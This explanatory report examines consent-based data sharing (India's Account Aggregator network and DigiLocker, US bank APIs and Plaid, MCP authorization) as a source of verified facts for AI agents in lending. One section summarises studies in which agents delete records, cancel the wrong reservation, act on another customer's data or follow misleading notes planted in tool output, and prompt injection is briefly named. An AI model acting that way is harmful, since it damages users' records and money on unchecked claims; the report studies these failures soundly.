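# Consent-based data sharing as a source of verified facts for AI agents

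## What an AI agent is told about its user, and what it can check

Consent-based data sharing moves a person's records from the organisation that holds them to another party once the person agrees. For example, a bank sends a lender six months of transactions because the customer approved the transfer, or a university confirms a degree to an employer because the graduate asked it to. A standing system that does this for many people and institutions is called a consented data rail. During 2026 several AI companies connected their products to such rails. The open question is whether the rails could give AI agents facts from a bank, a government register or another issuer, in place of what the user says.

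An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read data or take actions for a user over several steps. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* similarly defines it as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a cycle in which the software takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context from other resources, processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response. The cycle can repeat several times for one request.

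The difference between answering and acting is easy to see in lending. PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026), a trade-press report, opens with a customer who wants to refinance a loan and an agent that "stalls the moment it needs real financial data". The article compares two products that use Plaid, a US company that connects apps to many banks. ChatGPT reads a user's accounts to answer questions about personal finance, while agents from the company Sierra read them to carry a loan application forward. If an income figure is wrong, the ChatGPT user gets poor advice, but a Sierra agent can put the error into the application.

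### Facts that begin with the user

Suppose a borrower in India asks a lender's agent for a loan and types that she earns 60,000 rupees a month. The agent's software may copy the number into memory, a store of notes that it feeds back to the model in later sessions. By next month, the number will look like any other record on file. If the agent asks for proof of income, she can upload a payslip as a PDF. The typed number, the saved note and the payslip all come from her. A user-asserted fact is one that an agent treats as true only because the user typed or uploaded it, and it remains user-asserted even if it is stored in memory or appears on company letterhead.

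Many user-asserted facts are good, and some have no better source. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions still owing money to their parents, which ChatGPT can then save among its "Financial memories". No bank has a record of that debt, and no register lists a person's plan to buy a car next year.

Tools are the only way an agent can get facts from outside the conversation, but the information they return may still have come from the user. A lender's customer database, for example, may hold only the salary the borrower entered in a web form last spring. A verified fact is one whose source and integrity the agent or its operator has checked, though it can still be wrong if the source is wrong. NIST's digital identity glossary makes a similar distinction between a "claimed identity", which is an applicant's declaration of unvalidated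 and unverified personal attributes, and a "credible source", which is a body that can provide or validate such attributes.

Even a very capable model can notice that a user is wrong only if something it can read reveals the error. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the user gives the same instruction in two worlds, and everything the agent may read has the same distribution in both, then any agent acts with equal probability in both until it asks its first question. If the worlds are only similar, the two probabilities differ by at most the total-variation distance between the transcripts, which measures how well an ideal observer could tell them apart. The paper considers worlds with one matching record or two, but the argument also applies to the borrower. In one world she earns 60,000, and in the other she earns 52,000 but types the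 same words. An agent that can read only the chat approves her equally often in both. Telling it to be careful lowers approvals for the honest applicant as much as for the other one. Asking her again helps only if her answer would differ between the two worlds.

Zhao and colleagues hold agents to a look-or-ask standard: an agent may act only if it has seen that each claim behind the act is true, the user has resolved the doubt, or the agent has disclosed the doubt while the act can still be undone. They tested dozens of models on tasks where a tool result contradicts the user. In one, the user asks the agent to delete a folder and says it is empty, but the folder's record shows one item. Among 27 models from before the latest generation, the agent went ahead in 28 per cent of such runs, compared with 67 per cent when the user didn't make the remark. So a false claim about a record they had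 made the agents more careful, apparently because it gave them something to test.

A claim about some other record had the opposite effect. When the user asked to cancel Sophia Silva's reservation and the search displayed one reservation but reported two, 18 models cancelled in 65 per cent of runs. When the user added that there was only one, they cancelled in 78 per cent. The newest models in the study, from Anthropic and OpenAI, opened the second record every time and never cancelled. But when the search returned only the first match, with no sign of another, they cancelled in more than 90 per cent of runs. These models check well when something prompts them to, but a borrower's unsupported claim gives them no such prompt.

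Waqas, Golthi and colleagues (2025), in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance*, found a cruder form of deference in eleven models that do well at calling tools. In a multi-step task, they inserted one sentence in which the user recommended the wrong function. The models called it about 36 per cent of the time when the user sounded confident and 28 per cent when the user hedged. The models also followed a misleading note planted in a tool's output about 28 per cent of the time, which is a reason not to trust a fact merely because a tool returned it. These were 2025 models, and the false sentences were about which function to use, so the rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would treat a salary claim.

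### Getting a fact from somewhere else

The lender's agent needs a way to reach the borrower's bank, and the usual one is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside data and tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for building a custom link to each data source. Whoever has the data runs an MCP server, and the assistant connects to it as a client. According to the maintainers' release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the main developer kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. The protocol specifies how to make requests and replies, but whether a reply is complete depends on who built the server. Among the MCP and toolkit lookup tools in Zhao and colleagues' sample that cap their results, about two in five give no sign that more records exist.

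A server with private data must also check that the owner agreed to share it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) follows a desktop assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a company's file store, beginning from a cold start.

1. The assistant sends its request with no credentials. The file store refuses and points to an authorization server, the service that grants access on its behalf.
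2. The user logs in at the authorization server and consents to the access. This is the consent step, and the assistant never sees the password.
3. The authorization server issues an access token, a revocable digital key that lets an app read specified data without the user's password. The token works at this file store and nowhere else.
4. The assistant attaches the token to every request, and the file store checks it every time.
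5. If the assistant tries something the token does not cover, such as deleting a file, the store refuses and names the missing permission. The assistant must then apply for a wider token.

The user consents once, at step 2, but the agent may then make hundreds of calls, including some the user did not foresee. OAuth, the authorization standard MCP uses, has no way to check whether the user still wants these calls. Dissanayaka leaves that check to the agent's own software.

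The scope of consent matters as much as its timing. Tiwari (2021), speaking as Asia head of the Bank for International Settlements, observed in *Remarks at Account Aggregator Ecosystem Go-Live* that companies usually ask for consent at sign-up for a wide range of possible uses, which makes it "broad and sweeping". Granular consent, for which his example was India's then-new network, lets people decide which information goes to whom and for how long. Ending consent may not erase everything that was shared. When a ChatGPT user disconnects a bank account, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything the user and ChatGPT have already discussed stays in the chat history until the user deletes the conversation.

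A digital signature works without a live connection. The borrower's employer keeps a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The employer's software computes the signature from the private key and the exact text of a statement about her salary. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed that text and that nobody has altered it since. The *digital signature* entry in NIST's computer-security glossary lists proof of origin, proof of integrity, and non-repudiation, meaning that the signer cannot later deny having signed. These do not include proof that the statement is true. An employer who inflates a cousin's salary as a favour still produces a valid signature. A signed statement that the borrower keeps and can show to others is called a verifiable credential.

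### One income, four sources

The lender's agent can take the borrower's word, read her PDF, fetch her bank data with her consent, or check a credential that her employer signed. It fetches the bank data, which shows average monthly credits of 52,000 rupees. If the lender caps repayments at 40 per cent of income, using this figure lowers her maximum repayment from 24,000 rupees a month to 20,800.

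| What the agent relies on | Source | Integrity | Freshness | This person | Truth | Permission to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her word | Whoever is typing | Nothing to check | Unknown | Assumed | No | Yes, if she asks for the act; hard to prove later |
| Uploaded PDF | No | No | A printed date | A printed name | No | No |
| Bank data fetched with consent | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the day | Yes, if the lookup found the right account | Of the credits, not of her income | To read the data only |
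| Credential signed by her employer | Yes, if the agent knows the employer's key | Yes | As of the date of signing | Only if she proves it is hers | As good as the employer's records | No |

No row in the table has an unqualified yes in every column. The user's own statement is the weakest evidence of her income, but it is the only source that can convey her permission for anything beyond reading data.

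The 52,000 is the bank's verified figure for money arriving in her account, which may differ from her pay. She may have exaggerated, but it's also possible that her employer pays her 60,000 and withholds 8,000 for tax and pension, in which case the credential and the bank data disagree and both are right. She may have had a raise: four months at 48,000 and two at 60,000 average exactly 52,000, and then the figure she typed is the most current one in the file. The 52,000 could also be too high, for example if her brother has been paying back a loan into the same account. The verified average fits all of these explanations, so to choose among them the agent needs to see the individual transactions or ask her.

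The "this person" column matters because a lookup can return authentic data about the wrong person. Zhao and colleagues added to a simulated shop a second customer with the same name and postcode as the person writing in. When the lookup returned that other customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong person's records or used their payment method in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about one in five. A lookup that asked for the user's street, and released an account only if it matched, removed the errors without reducing the number of completed tasks, at least for a truthful user who knew the address.

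An agent may be able to read a user's data without being allowed to act on it, or to act without seeing the data. ChatGPT's finance feature can read balances, transactions, investments and debts but cannot change anything in the accounts. With its payment feature, an agent can pay without access to the card details, and every purchase requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). A borrower who lets an agent read six months of transactions has not agreed to let it sign a loan agreement. To sign, the agent needs delegated authority, which is the user's provable permission for it to do particular things on the user's behalf. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked the public how an agent should prove such authority, among other questions, but did not offer an answer.

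### Where opinion divides

People who want agents to rely on more than the borrower's word disagree about where the facts should come from. Some favour regulated consent networks such as India's, where licensed Account Aggregators carry consents and encrypted financial data without reading the data. Others point out that agents can already use bank APIs, the interfaces through which software reads a bank's records, through commercial data aggregators such as Plaid, which do have access to the data. Sierra says its agent asks a loan applicant for bank access during the conversation and uses the data to assess income. Advocates of verifiable credentials would rather the borrower held the signed facts herself and showed only what the lender needs. Sceptics argue that current forms of consent do not cover an agent at all, because the person approves before anyone knows what the agent will do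 with the data.

The dispute is partly about reliability, and whether an agent that reads a salary of 52,000 in a borrower's records makes better decisions than one that is told 60,000, or only more confident ones. It is also about security. A standing connection to a bank account can be stolen, and the records an agent reads can contain text that it wrongly treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection. The third issue is control. Whoever runs the data-sharing system can decide which agents connect to it and on what terms, and a borrower whose agent cannot connect has to go back to typing in her salary.

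## The case for regulated consent networks: India's Account Aggregator and DigiLocker

Indian lenders used to ask borrowers for either a PDF of their bank transactions or their net-banking password, according to Kawale (2026) in *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1*. A borrower can alter a PDF, and anyone who has her password can sign in as her. The Account Aggregator network replaces both methods by sending the transactions from her bank to the lender with her approval.

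Besides the customer, each transfer involves three companies. A Financial Information Provider (FIP), such as her bank, holds the data. A Financial Information User (FIU), such as a lender, requests it. An Account Aggregator (AA) collects her consent and carries the encrypted data from the FIP to the FIU.

### The argument for a go-between that cannot read

*Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (DEPA), a 2020 discussion draft from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, makes the policy case for secure, consent-based data sharing as a way to accelerate financial inclusion. It proposes consent managers, companies that manage a person's permissions and pass along encrypted data they cannot see. At the launch of the Account Aggregator network, Tiwari summarised DEPA as calling for open technical standards and for consent that is granular, revocable, auditable and secure.

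Data sharing matters for financial inclusion because lenders want collateral. Tiwari pointed out that young people take time to build up property and the poor never do. He argued that transaction records, which he called "information capital", could partly make up for this. A borrower with no house to pledge could instead show a lender months of steady credits in her account. In his view, the obstacle was that the companies holding the records had in practice become their owners, since people could not easily take the records elsewhere.

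A bank could send the data straight to the lender. The argument for using a third company, the Account Aggregator (AA), is that a business that only carries data has fewer reasons to read it than one that also lends money or sells insurance. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, created this class of company in 2016. Sahamati (2025), the network's industry body, describes AAs as "mandated to operate as a consent manager for the citizens".

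The Reserve Bank of India (2025) issued the current directions in November 2025, and they tightly restrict what an AA may do. An AA may not run any other business, apart from investing its spare cash. It may not support transactions by customers, ask for their bank passwords or PINs, or outsource the aggregation work. It does not own customers' financial information and may not keep it on its systems. The central bank can inspect an AA at any time and can cancel its registration.

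These rules forbid an AA to keep or exploit the data. The encryption that prevents it from reading the data comes from separate technical specifications, which the central bank expects its regulated companies to follow. A lender's agent that gets its figures this way does not rely on numbers the borrower typed in or on a middleman's copy of her records.

### A loan application, step by step

The borrower first registers with an AA, which must authenticate her itself before giving her an address, such as her mobile number followed by the AA's name. The AA then asks her bank for accounts that match her identifiers. The bank returns masked account numbers, she picks the ones to link, and the bank confirms the link with her, for example through a one-time code. ReBIT's *NBFC* (2023), the interface specification from the central bank's technology subsidiary, covers each of these exchanges.

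An agent could receive a stranger's records at this point, the error that Zhao and colleagues produced with two customers who shared a name and postcode. In July 2026 Sahamati tightened the lookup rules in its code of conduct for members (Sahamati, 2026). Banks and other providers regulated by the central bank must match the customer's mobile number. If they have her tax number (PAN) on file, they must match that too and reject any request that offers only a date of birth as the second identifier.

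The lender now sends the AA a consent request. The lender cannot yet see her accounts and takes no direct part in creating the consent. If she approves, the AA generates a consent artefact, a signed, machine-readable record of what data may move, to whom, for what purpose and for how long. Sahamati's *Consent Artefact* is a published sample for a one-time loan application.

| Field | Value in the sample | What it means for the borrower |
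|---|---|---|
| Start and expiry | 6 to 26 December 2019 | The lender can fetch data only during these 20 days |
| Mode | Store | The lender may keep a copy; other modes include view only |
| Fetch type | One-time | The lender fetches once, not periodically |
| Consent types | Profile, summary, transactions | Personal details, the value of the account and a list of entries |
| Consumer, provider, customer | An FIU, an FIP and an AA address | Who receives, who sends and whose data it is |
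| Purpose | Code 103, with the words "To process borrower's loan application" | What the lender may use the data for |
| Data range | 1 June to 1 December 2019 | Six months of history |
| Data life | 15 days | How long the lender may process the data after receiving it |
| Frequency | Once a day | The most often the lender may ask |
| Digital signature | A string of characters | Lets the bank and the lender detect a forged or altered consent |

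The directions also require an address to notify every time someone uses the artefact to get data, which the sample leaves out.

The purpose code is the least precise part of the record, with only five possible values. Setu, which supplies software for connecting to the network, lists 103 as "Aggregated statement" and 105 as one-time access, yet the sample uses 103 for a one-time loan check. The borrower learns more from the words beside the code than from the number. Sahamati's members have tried to fix this by agreeing on a code and template for each common use.

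Other settings can narrow a request. Setu's guide includes an optional filter that could, for example, limit a request to transactions of 20,000 rupees or more. This would help with the borrower's average of 52,000 rupees by including her salary and excluding small repayments from her brother, but it would also exclude a small second income.

Sahamati's code allows one purpose per consent. A lender therefore needs one consent to decide whether a borrower qualifies for a loan and another to monitor her account for repayment risk. The code also bars the lender from asking for a broader consent so that it can use the same data to sell her something else.

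She approves on a screen that belongs to the AA, even when it appears inside the lender's app. Under the code, a set of interfaces with no screens does not qualify. ReBIT added standards in April 2026, which Sahamati's *ReBIT's AA Client Standards* (2026) summarises. They ban pre-ticked boxes, require clear Accept and Reject buttons and two-factor login, and tie the phone app to a particular SIM and device. Sahamati's newsletter *Varta* (2026) gave 31 October 2026 as the date for compliance. The lender's agent can therefore send a request and wait, but the system is designed for a person to answer it. She may not read the screen first. A managing director of State Bank of India argued in December 2025 that most customers don't read the fine print, according to Rediff Money's *SBI MD* (2025).

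Once the AA has signed the artefact, it sends a copy to the bank, and the lender can request the data. According to *Key Material*, guidance from the AA OneMoney, the lender's software makes a new key pair that works for only one session, adds a 256-bit random number and signs the whole request.

The lender and the bank agree on an encryption key using elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman. Both start from the same public point *G* on a mathematical curve. The lender picks a secret number *a* and sends the point *aG*, and the bank picks a secret number *b* and sends *bG*. Each multiplies the point it receives by its own secret number, so both arrive at *abG*. The AA relays *aG* and *bG*, but nobody knows a practical way to get *abG* from them without *a* or *b*. The lender and the bank derive the key from *abG*, and the bank encrypts the data with it. Sahamati's *Annexure A* sets the minimum at 128-bit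 AES, a standard cipher, in a mode that also reveals tampering.

For this reason Setu calls AAs "data-blind". Setu also describes the key exchange as anonymous, meaning that it does not prove whose point arrived. An AA therefore stays blind only if each side uses keys that really belong to the other, because a dishonest relay could substitute its own points and read everything. To guard against this, the lender signs the request that carries its point, and members can look up one another's signature-checking keys in a registry that Sahamati runs.

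Before sending any data, the bank must check that the consent is valid, that the dates and use match, and that the AA is genuine. It then signs and encrypts the data and passes it to the AA, where the lender collects it with a session number. The lender and the bank never call each other directly.

The file the lender decrypts has sections for profile, summary and transactions, but none for income. The agent has to work out the 52,000 itself, and it can mistake a loan repayment for pay even though every line in the file is a verified fact. If a statement from the AA differs from the bank's own books, the bank's books prevail under the directions. If those books are wrong, the borrower has to dispute them with her bank.

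### When the consent runs out

In the sample, the consent expires on 26 December. If the lender fetches the data that day, the 15-day data life lets it keep processing the data until 10 January, after the consent has expired. Sahamati's code then expects the lender to "delete" the data, but this means a soft delete, in which the lender must stop using the data and may archive it for as long as other laws require.

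Every consent in the network must be revocable. The borrower can withdraw all or part of a consent through her AA. If she starts in the lender's or her bank's app, it must direct her to the AA to finish. Closing her AA profile revokes every consent attached to it. Revocation stops future fetches but doesn't retrieve data the lender already has, such as six months of transactions, so revoking a one-time consent has an effect only before the lender receives the data.

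Sahamati publishes a sample consent for lenders that want to monitor a borrower's accounts in case she falls behind. It runs for two years, allows five fetches a month and lets the lender keep each batch of data for one month. Under the code of conduct, a lender may fetch monitoring data only while the loan is active, and collection data only when a payment is more than a day late. For a loan of less than a year, the consent may last at most three months beyond the loan, so a two-month loan can carry a five-month consent.

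The bank can enforce some of these limits by refusing to send data when a consent has expired or been revoked. Nobody else in the network can see what the lender does with the file after decrypting it. The central bank's directions bar the lender, like the AA, from using the data for anything the consent artefact does not cover. But the inspection and cancellation powers in those directions apply to AAs, and the lender answers to whichever regulator licensed it. Sahamati's code is mandatory for members on most of these points, but it relies on checklists, reviews and public dashboards and does not cover penalties.

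This weakness matters more in practice when an agent reads the data. A loan officer mostly forgets a statement after using it for a decision, but an agent's software may write the 52,000 into memory. Unless the lender applies the 15-day limit to that note, the figure will remain there after the permission expires. The artefact identifies the lender as the recipient, but the sample has no field for the software that reads the data on the lender's behalf.

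### DigiLocker: documents from the body that issued them

The AA network carries financial records. DigiLocker, a separate Indian government service, provides documents such as school marksheets, degrees and driving licences. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched it in 2015.

A DigiLocker account can contain issued documents and uploaded documents. Issued documents come from the body responsible for them, such as a school board or a transport authority. The account stores a link to the issuer's record, which DigiLocker uses to fetch the document. Uploaded documents are files the user added, such as a photograph of a certificate. The marks on an uploaded marksheet are still user-asserted facts, even though the marksheet is in a government app alongside issued documents.

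To obtain a document, an organisation first registers with DigiLocker as a requester. It then sends the user to DigiLocker, where she signs in, sees what the requester wants, and agrees or declines. If she agrees, the requester receives an access token and uses it to fetch the documents she chose to share. This process follows OAuth, the authorization standard that MCP also uses. A requester can ask for uploaded files as well as issued ones, so its software has to check which kind it received. DigiLocker also displays documents to their owners in its own app, so it handles them in readable form, unlike an AA relaying bank data to a lender.

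In February 2017 the Indian government amended its rules on digital lockers so that organisations may accept digitally signed documents from a locker as equivalent to the paper originals. When a requester fetches an issued document through its link, the rules treat the document as coming directly from the issuer. Scans that users upload do not have this status.

The distinction matters in recruiting students for foreign universities, where an offer can depend on a marksheet that the applicant supplies. In August 2026, the Association of Australian Education Representatives in India (AAERI), whose members recruit Indian students for Australian institutions, introduced AAERI Verify, which checks documents through DigiLocker. A recruiter who receives a scan has to trust it or write to the school board, whereas the issued marksheet, shared with the student's consent, is the board's own record.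 An AI agent that sorts applications could likewise check where an issued marksheet came from, but could only look for signs of forgery in a scan. This helps only students whose school board or university has joined DigiLocker as an issuer, and others still have to upload their documents.

The recruiter is not a financial company and does not need to be one, because DigiLocker accepts requesters from outside finance. More kinds of organisation can therefore use DigiLocker than the AA network.

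### The scale of the two systems

By 30 October 2026 the AA network had 177 FIPs, 16 AAs and 1,212 FIUs, and had handled more than 7 billion data shares on about 620 million consents, according to IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026). A month later, Kawale reported slightly different counts of 17 AAs and 176 FIPs, and more than 295 million data shares a month.

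Those totals work out to about 11 shares per consent. Some consents cover several banks, but a one-time loan check at one bank produces one share, so repeated fetches must account for much of the traffic. The typical user of the network looks more like a lender or budgeting app that comes back every few days than a borrower with a single application. Agents that monitor a person's finances would add to these repeated fetches.

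Growth has come from the companies that want data. The finance ministry's Department of Financial Services counted 776 FIUs and 180 FIPs at the end of September 2025. Thirteen months later, the number of FIUs had grown by more than half, while the number of FIPs had fallen by three. At the end of March 2026, the department counted 2.88 billion accounts able to share data, of which users had linked 284.6 million, or about one in ten.

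Not every request succeeds. *Account aggregator network gets a rate card; tech middlemen cut out* (Kawale, 2026) reports that from December 2026, banks earn a fee for delivering data only if they meet a minimum monthly success rate, which starts at 80 per cent and then rises. At the starting rate, a bank can fail one request in five and still be paid. An agent needs a fallback for those cases, and the obvious one is to ask the borrower for a PDF.

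DigiLocker has hundreds of millions of registered users, but this is weak evidence of how often organisations obtain documents through it, because people can register and never share anything.

### Where the regulated perimeter ends

The AA network's promises apply among companies that a regulator can punish. Under the central bank's directions, an FIU is "an entity registered with and regulated by any financial sector regulator". The five regulators for this purpose are the central bank, the securities, insurance and pension regulators, and the finance ministry's Department of Revenue. A company that builds AI models or assistants cannot be an FIU if it is not registered with any of them, however good its security is.

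Under Sahamati's code, a holding company that is not itself registered and regulated is not eligible, so an AI developer that bought an Indian lender would still have no right to fetch data in its own name. If the developer obtained a licence and became a financial information user (FIU) itself, it would have to keep its assistant within that licence. The code requires a securities licence for investment advice and an insurance licence for nudges towards insurance products, and the purpose code for budgeting does not widen what either licence allows. A general-purpose assistant that answers any question about money would therefore need several licences or strict limits on what it answers.

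An AI company can also work for an FIU as a supplier. Kawale describes companies already in that position, the technology service providers, which connect lenders and banks to AAs and which the regulators do not supervise directly. A lender that runs its loan agent on another company's model remains the FIU and is responsible for the data. The directions forbid it to disclose the data except as the consent artefact specifies, but they do not make clear whether sending six months of transactions to an outside model counts as disclosure. The borrower, who approved a transfer to her lender, may never learn that a second company processed her data.

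An AA may also deliver a customer's data to the customer. Under the 2026 standards, the AA app must protect downloaded files with a password and a watermark and mask some details, but nothing in the network governs what the customer does with the files afterward. If she uploads one to a chatbot, the chatbot can treat the bank's data only as a user-asserted fact unless it can check a signature on the file.

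Fi Money, an Indian money-management app, made it much easier for customers to share their financial data. FinTech BizNews' *Fi Money Debuts MCP Server* (July 2025) reported that the company had launched an MCP server through which users can share their consolidated finances with any AI tool they choose, including bank accounts, mutual funds, loans, insurance, provident-fund savings, property and gold. FF News reported that the server was open to all Fi users, with sample questions such as how much money the user will have at 40.

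Only part of that consolidated picture can come through AAs. Bank deposits, mutual funds and insurance policies are on the central bank's list of information that AAs may carry. Loans, provident-fund savings and property are not, so Fi must get them some other way, and the user may have typed some of them in. The bank's signature does not cover a summary that Fi assembled afterwards, so the assistant can check that the data came from Fi's server but has to rely on Fi for where it came from before that.

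The legal protections change at the same point.

| Protection | Bank data with a regulated FIU | The same data with an assistant the user chose |
|---|---|---|
| Who may receive it | Only a company under a financial regulator | Any AI tool that can connect |
| Purpose | The one in the consent artefact | Whatever the assistant's terms allow |
| Time limit | Data life, then archive only | The assistant's own retention policy |
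| Withdrawal | Through the AA, which stops further fetches | The AA can cut off new data to Fi; copies in the assistant stay until its operator deletes them |
| Complaints | The FIU, or the AA, which has one month to respond, then the central bank's ombudsman | The assistant's operator, then India's data protection authority |

The authority in the last row enforces the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, India's general privacy law. The Act also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in India, but the government's November 2025 rules gave companies 18 months to meet most of the Act's duties. Until those duties apply, the user depends mainly on the assistant's own terms.

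People who favour Fi's approach can fairly reply that the records concern the user, that she could always have read them out to an adviser, and that a network claiming to give people control of their data is in a weak position to object when they use it. FF News described the server in those terms, as an innovation that gives individuals "the power to activate their own data". But the case for AAs depends on every company that receives the data accepting the same limits, and the company behind the assistant has accepted none of them. The code of conduct forbids an FIU to obtain a second consent that widens the use of data it fetched through an AA. Connecting an assistant might amount to such a consent, or the customer might only be looking at her own records through new software. That depends on the purpose she first approved, and neither the code nor the directions address the case.

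*A Framework For AI Agents in Account Aggregator Ecosystem*, a draft design paper from Sahamati's research arm, discusses how to govern AI agents that act on consumers' financial data within the network. The draft is not binding. For now, a bank, insurer or licensed adviser in India can give its own agent verified bank data under enforced rules, but a general-purpose assistant can get much of the same data only after those rules no longer cover it.

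## The case for bank APIs and commercial data aggregators

A general-purpose assistant cannot join India's Account Aggregator network, but in the United States it can already read bank accounts through the connections that budgeting and payment apps use. The argument for relying on these connections is mostly practical. They reach thousands of banks, and banks and aggregators keep improving them because customers want them to work. Assistants can use them without waiting for a regulator to license a new kind of company or for employers to start signing credentials.

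At least 100 million Americans had let a company read their financial accounts by 2022, according to *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights*, a 2024 rule from the U.S. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The agency estimated that companies accessed, or tried to access, those accounts between 50 and 100 billion times that year. India's network now handles about 3.5 billion data shares a year. The two figures are not directly comparable because the American one includes failed attempts, but even the lower American estimate is about 14 times the Indian figure.

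In *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance*, Robinson (2026), chief technology officer of the data aggregator Plaid, argues that an AI product needs access to many institutions and account types before it can offer anything useful about a person's whole finances. Plaid connects more than 12,000 institutions and nearly every major type of account, from current accounts to crypto wallets. Robinson adds that AI products also need help reading the data, because banks describe transactions in cryptic and inconsistent ways.

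Plaid therefore trained a model on de-identified transactions from its network to work out who received each payment and why. At this step, the Indian lender's agent might mistake the brother's repayments for pay. Robinson reports that the model classifies income 48 per cent more accurately but gives no baseline, so the claim could mean that accuracy rose from 60 per cent to 89, or that Plaid cut its errors by about half. Either way, the amount and date of the credit come from the bank, but the label "income" comes from Plaid's model, so an agent that records all three as bank data will treat an aggregator's guess as a verified fact.

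These systems also reach fewer people than the count of 12,000 institutions suggests. Shah (2026), in *40 million Americans are unnecessarily locked out of open banking*, points out that they identify customers by their usernames and passwords, which excludes people who do not bank online.

### From shared passwords to tokens

For years, most aggregators got their data by screen scraping. The customer typed her bank username and password into an app, and the aggregator's software logged in as her and copied the figures from the bank's web pages. The CFPB credits scraping with the fast growth of American data sharing, but says that it spreads copies of people's passwords from company to company and collects more data than the app needs. The same password usually lets its holder both view statements and make transfers, so the customer cannot give an app access to her statements alone. To stop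 a scraper, she has to change her password, which cuts off every other app that uses it.

With a token-based API, the customer logs in at her bank, and the bank gives the aggregator an access token for the data she approved. American banks have been adopting this method without a rule requiring it. American Banker's *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026) reports that Truist, one of the largest US banks, agreed in March 2026 to move its customers to a tokenised connection with Plaid. JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and Citi had already signed similar agreements with aggregators. Supporters of the market approach can fairly cite these agreements as evidence for their view, since the banks acted while the federal rule was frozen. But screen scraping was more than twenty years old by then, and some banks stopped work on data sharing to wait for the rule.

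Competition has not ended scraping either. In October 2025 Wells Fargo sent two cease-and-desist letters to Trustly, an aggregator, and PNC Bank also told it to stop. Both banks wanted Trustly to connect through Akoya, the company that runs their data interfaces. Trustly stopped using Wells Fargo's logos but kept scraping, according to American Banker. Akoya has asked the CFPB to ban scraping, which would bring Akoya more business.

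Scraping "remains prevalent", according to *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Consumer Finance Monitor, and Congress may protect it. The GUARD Financial Data Act, a bill to update the main federal law on financial privacy, would make aggregators disclose the risks of scraping and let customers opt out. Banks could not block scrapers for customers who had not opted out. The bill would also require disclosures to customers about AI use and data retention.

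### One connection from start to finish

If an American user wants ChatGPT to see her current account and her bank offers a token-based API, the process uses OAuth, as MCP does, but with an aggregator between ChatGPT and the bank.

1. **Request.** She chooses to connect an account in ChatGPT, which passes her to Plaid, and she picks her bank from a list.
2. **Redirect.** Plaid sends her browser or phone to the bank's own login page. The link identifies Plaid, lists the data it wants and gives an address to which the bank should return her.
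3. **Login.** She signs in at the bank, which may also ask for a one-time code. Neither Plaid nor OpenAI receives her password.
4. **Scope.** The bank shows her what Plaid has requested. She might share the current account and leave out her savings.
5. **Token.** The bank returns her to Plaid with a short-lived code. Plaid's server exchanges this code, together with proof of Plaid's own identity, for an access token. Because the exchange takes place between servers, the token never passes through her browser.
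6. **Fetch.** Plaid uses the token to collect her balances and transactions, sorts them and passes them to OpenAI. The first sync can take a few minutes.
7. **Refresh.** Access tokens typically expire quickly, so the bank can also issue a refresh token, which lasts longer and serves only to obtain new access tokens. Plaid can then keep fetching data for weeks or months while she is away.
8. **Revocation.** She can disconnect in ChatGPT, remove the app's access in Plaid Portal, Plaid's page for managing connections, or, if her bank offers the option, cancel the permission there. The bank then refuses the tokens, but data that OpenAI already has stays there until OpenAI deletes it.

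OpenAI never deals with her bank. It checks that the data came from Plaid and trusts Plaid for the rest, whereas an Indian lender can check the bank's own signature on the file. If her bank has no API, a single step replaces the second, third and fourth, and she types her bank password into the aggregator's window. A Plaid representative told American Banker that Plaid uses encrypted APIs to connect accounts to ChatGPT, but that doesn't show how many of the 12,000 institutions supply data to Plaid through tokens.

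### Mandated access and the American market

British and EU banks must let a third party read a customer's payment account if the customer agrees and a financial regulator has authorised the third party. This requirement comes from Britain's open banking regime, launched in 2018, and the EU's payment services directive, PSD2, which took effect across member states by 2019, according to retailbank-org's online explainer *Open banking* (2026). An AI company would need that authorisation itself or a partner that has it. This condition is lighter than India's, because the company needs permission to read accounts rather than a licence to lend or sell insurance.

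In the United States, access to bank data has grown out of contracts between banks, aggregators and apps. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* describes a continuing debate over whether industry or regulators should lead, and a related dispute over whether the data belongs to the customer or the bank. The best argument for the market-led approach is the number of people using it. Britain announced 10 million open banking users in July 2024. The United States, with about five times the population, had at least ten times as many users by 2022. But much of that growth came from scraping, so the comparison is better evidence of demand for data sharing than of its safety.

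If every bank wrote its own API, an aggregator would have to build thousands of separate links. The Financial Data Exchange (FDX), an industry body, publishes a common specification so that software can read a balance or a transaction the same way at different banks. Eyal Sivan, an FDX board member, told American Banker that adopting such a standard lowers a bank's costs and that getting ahead of the federal rule is "a bonus". Under the 2024 rule, following a recognised standard counts as evidence that a company's accuracy policies are reasonable.

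### ChatGPT's finance feature

On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began letting US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan connect their bank accounts through Plaid, on the web and iPhone. More than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money. On 25 June, OpenAI extended the feature to the cheaper Plus plan and added Android. Supported institutions include Chase, Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, American Express and Capital One, according to Quartz (2026).

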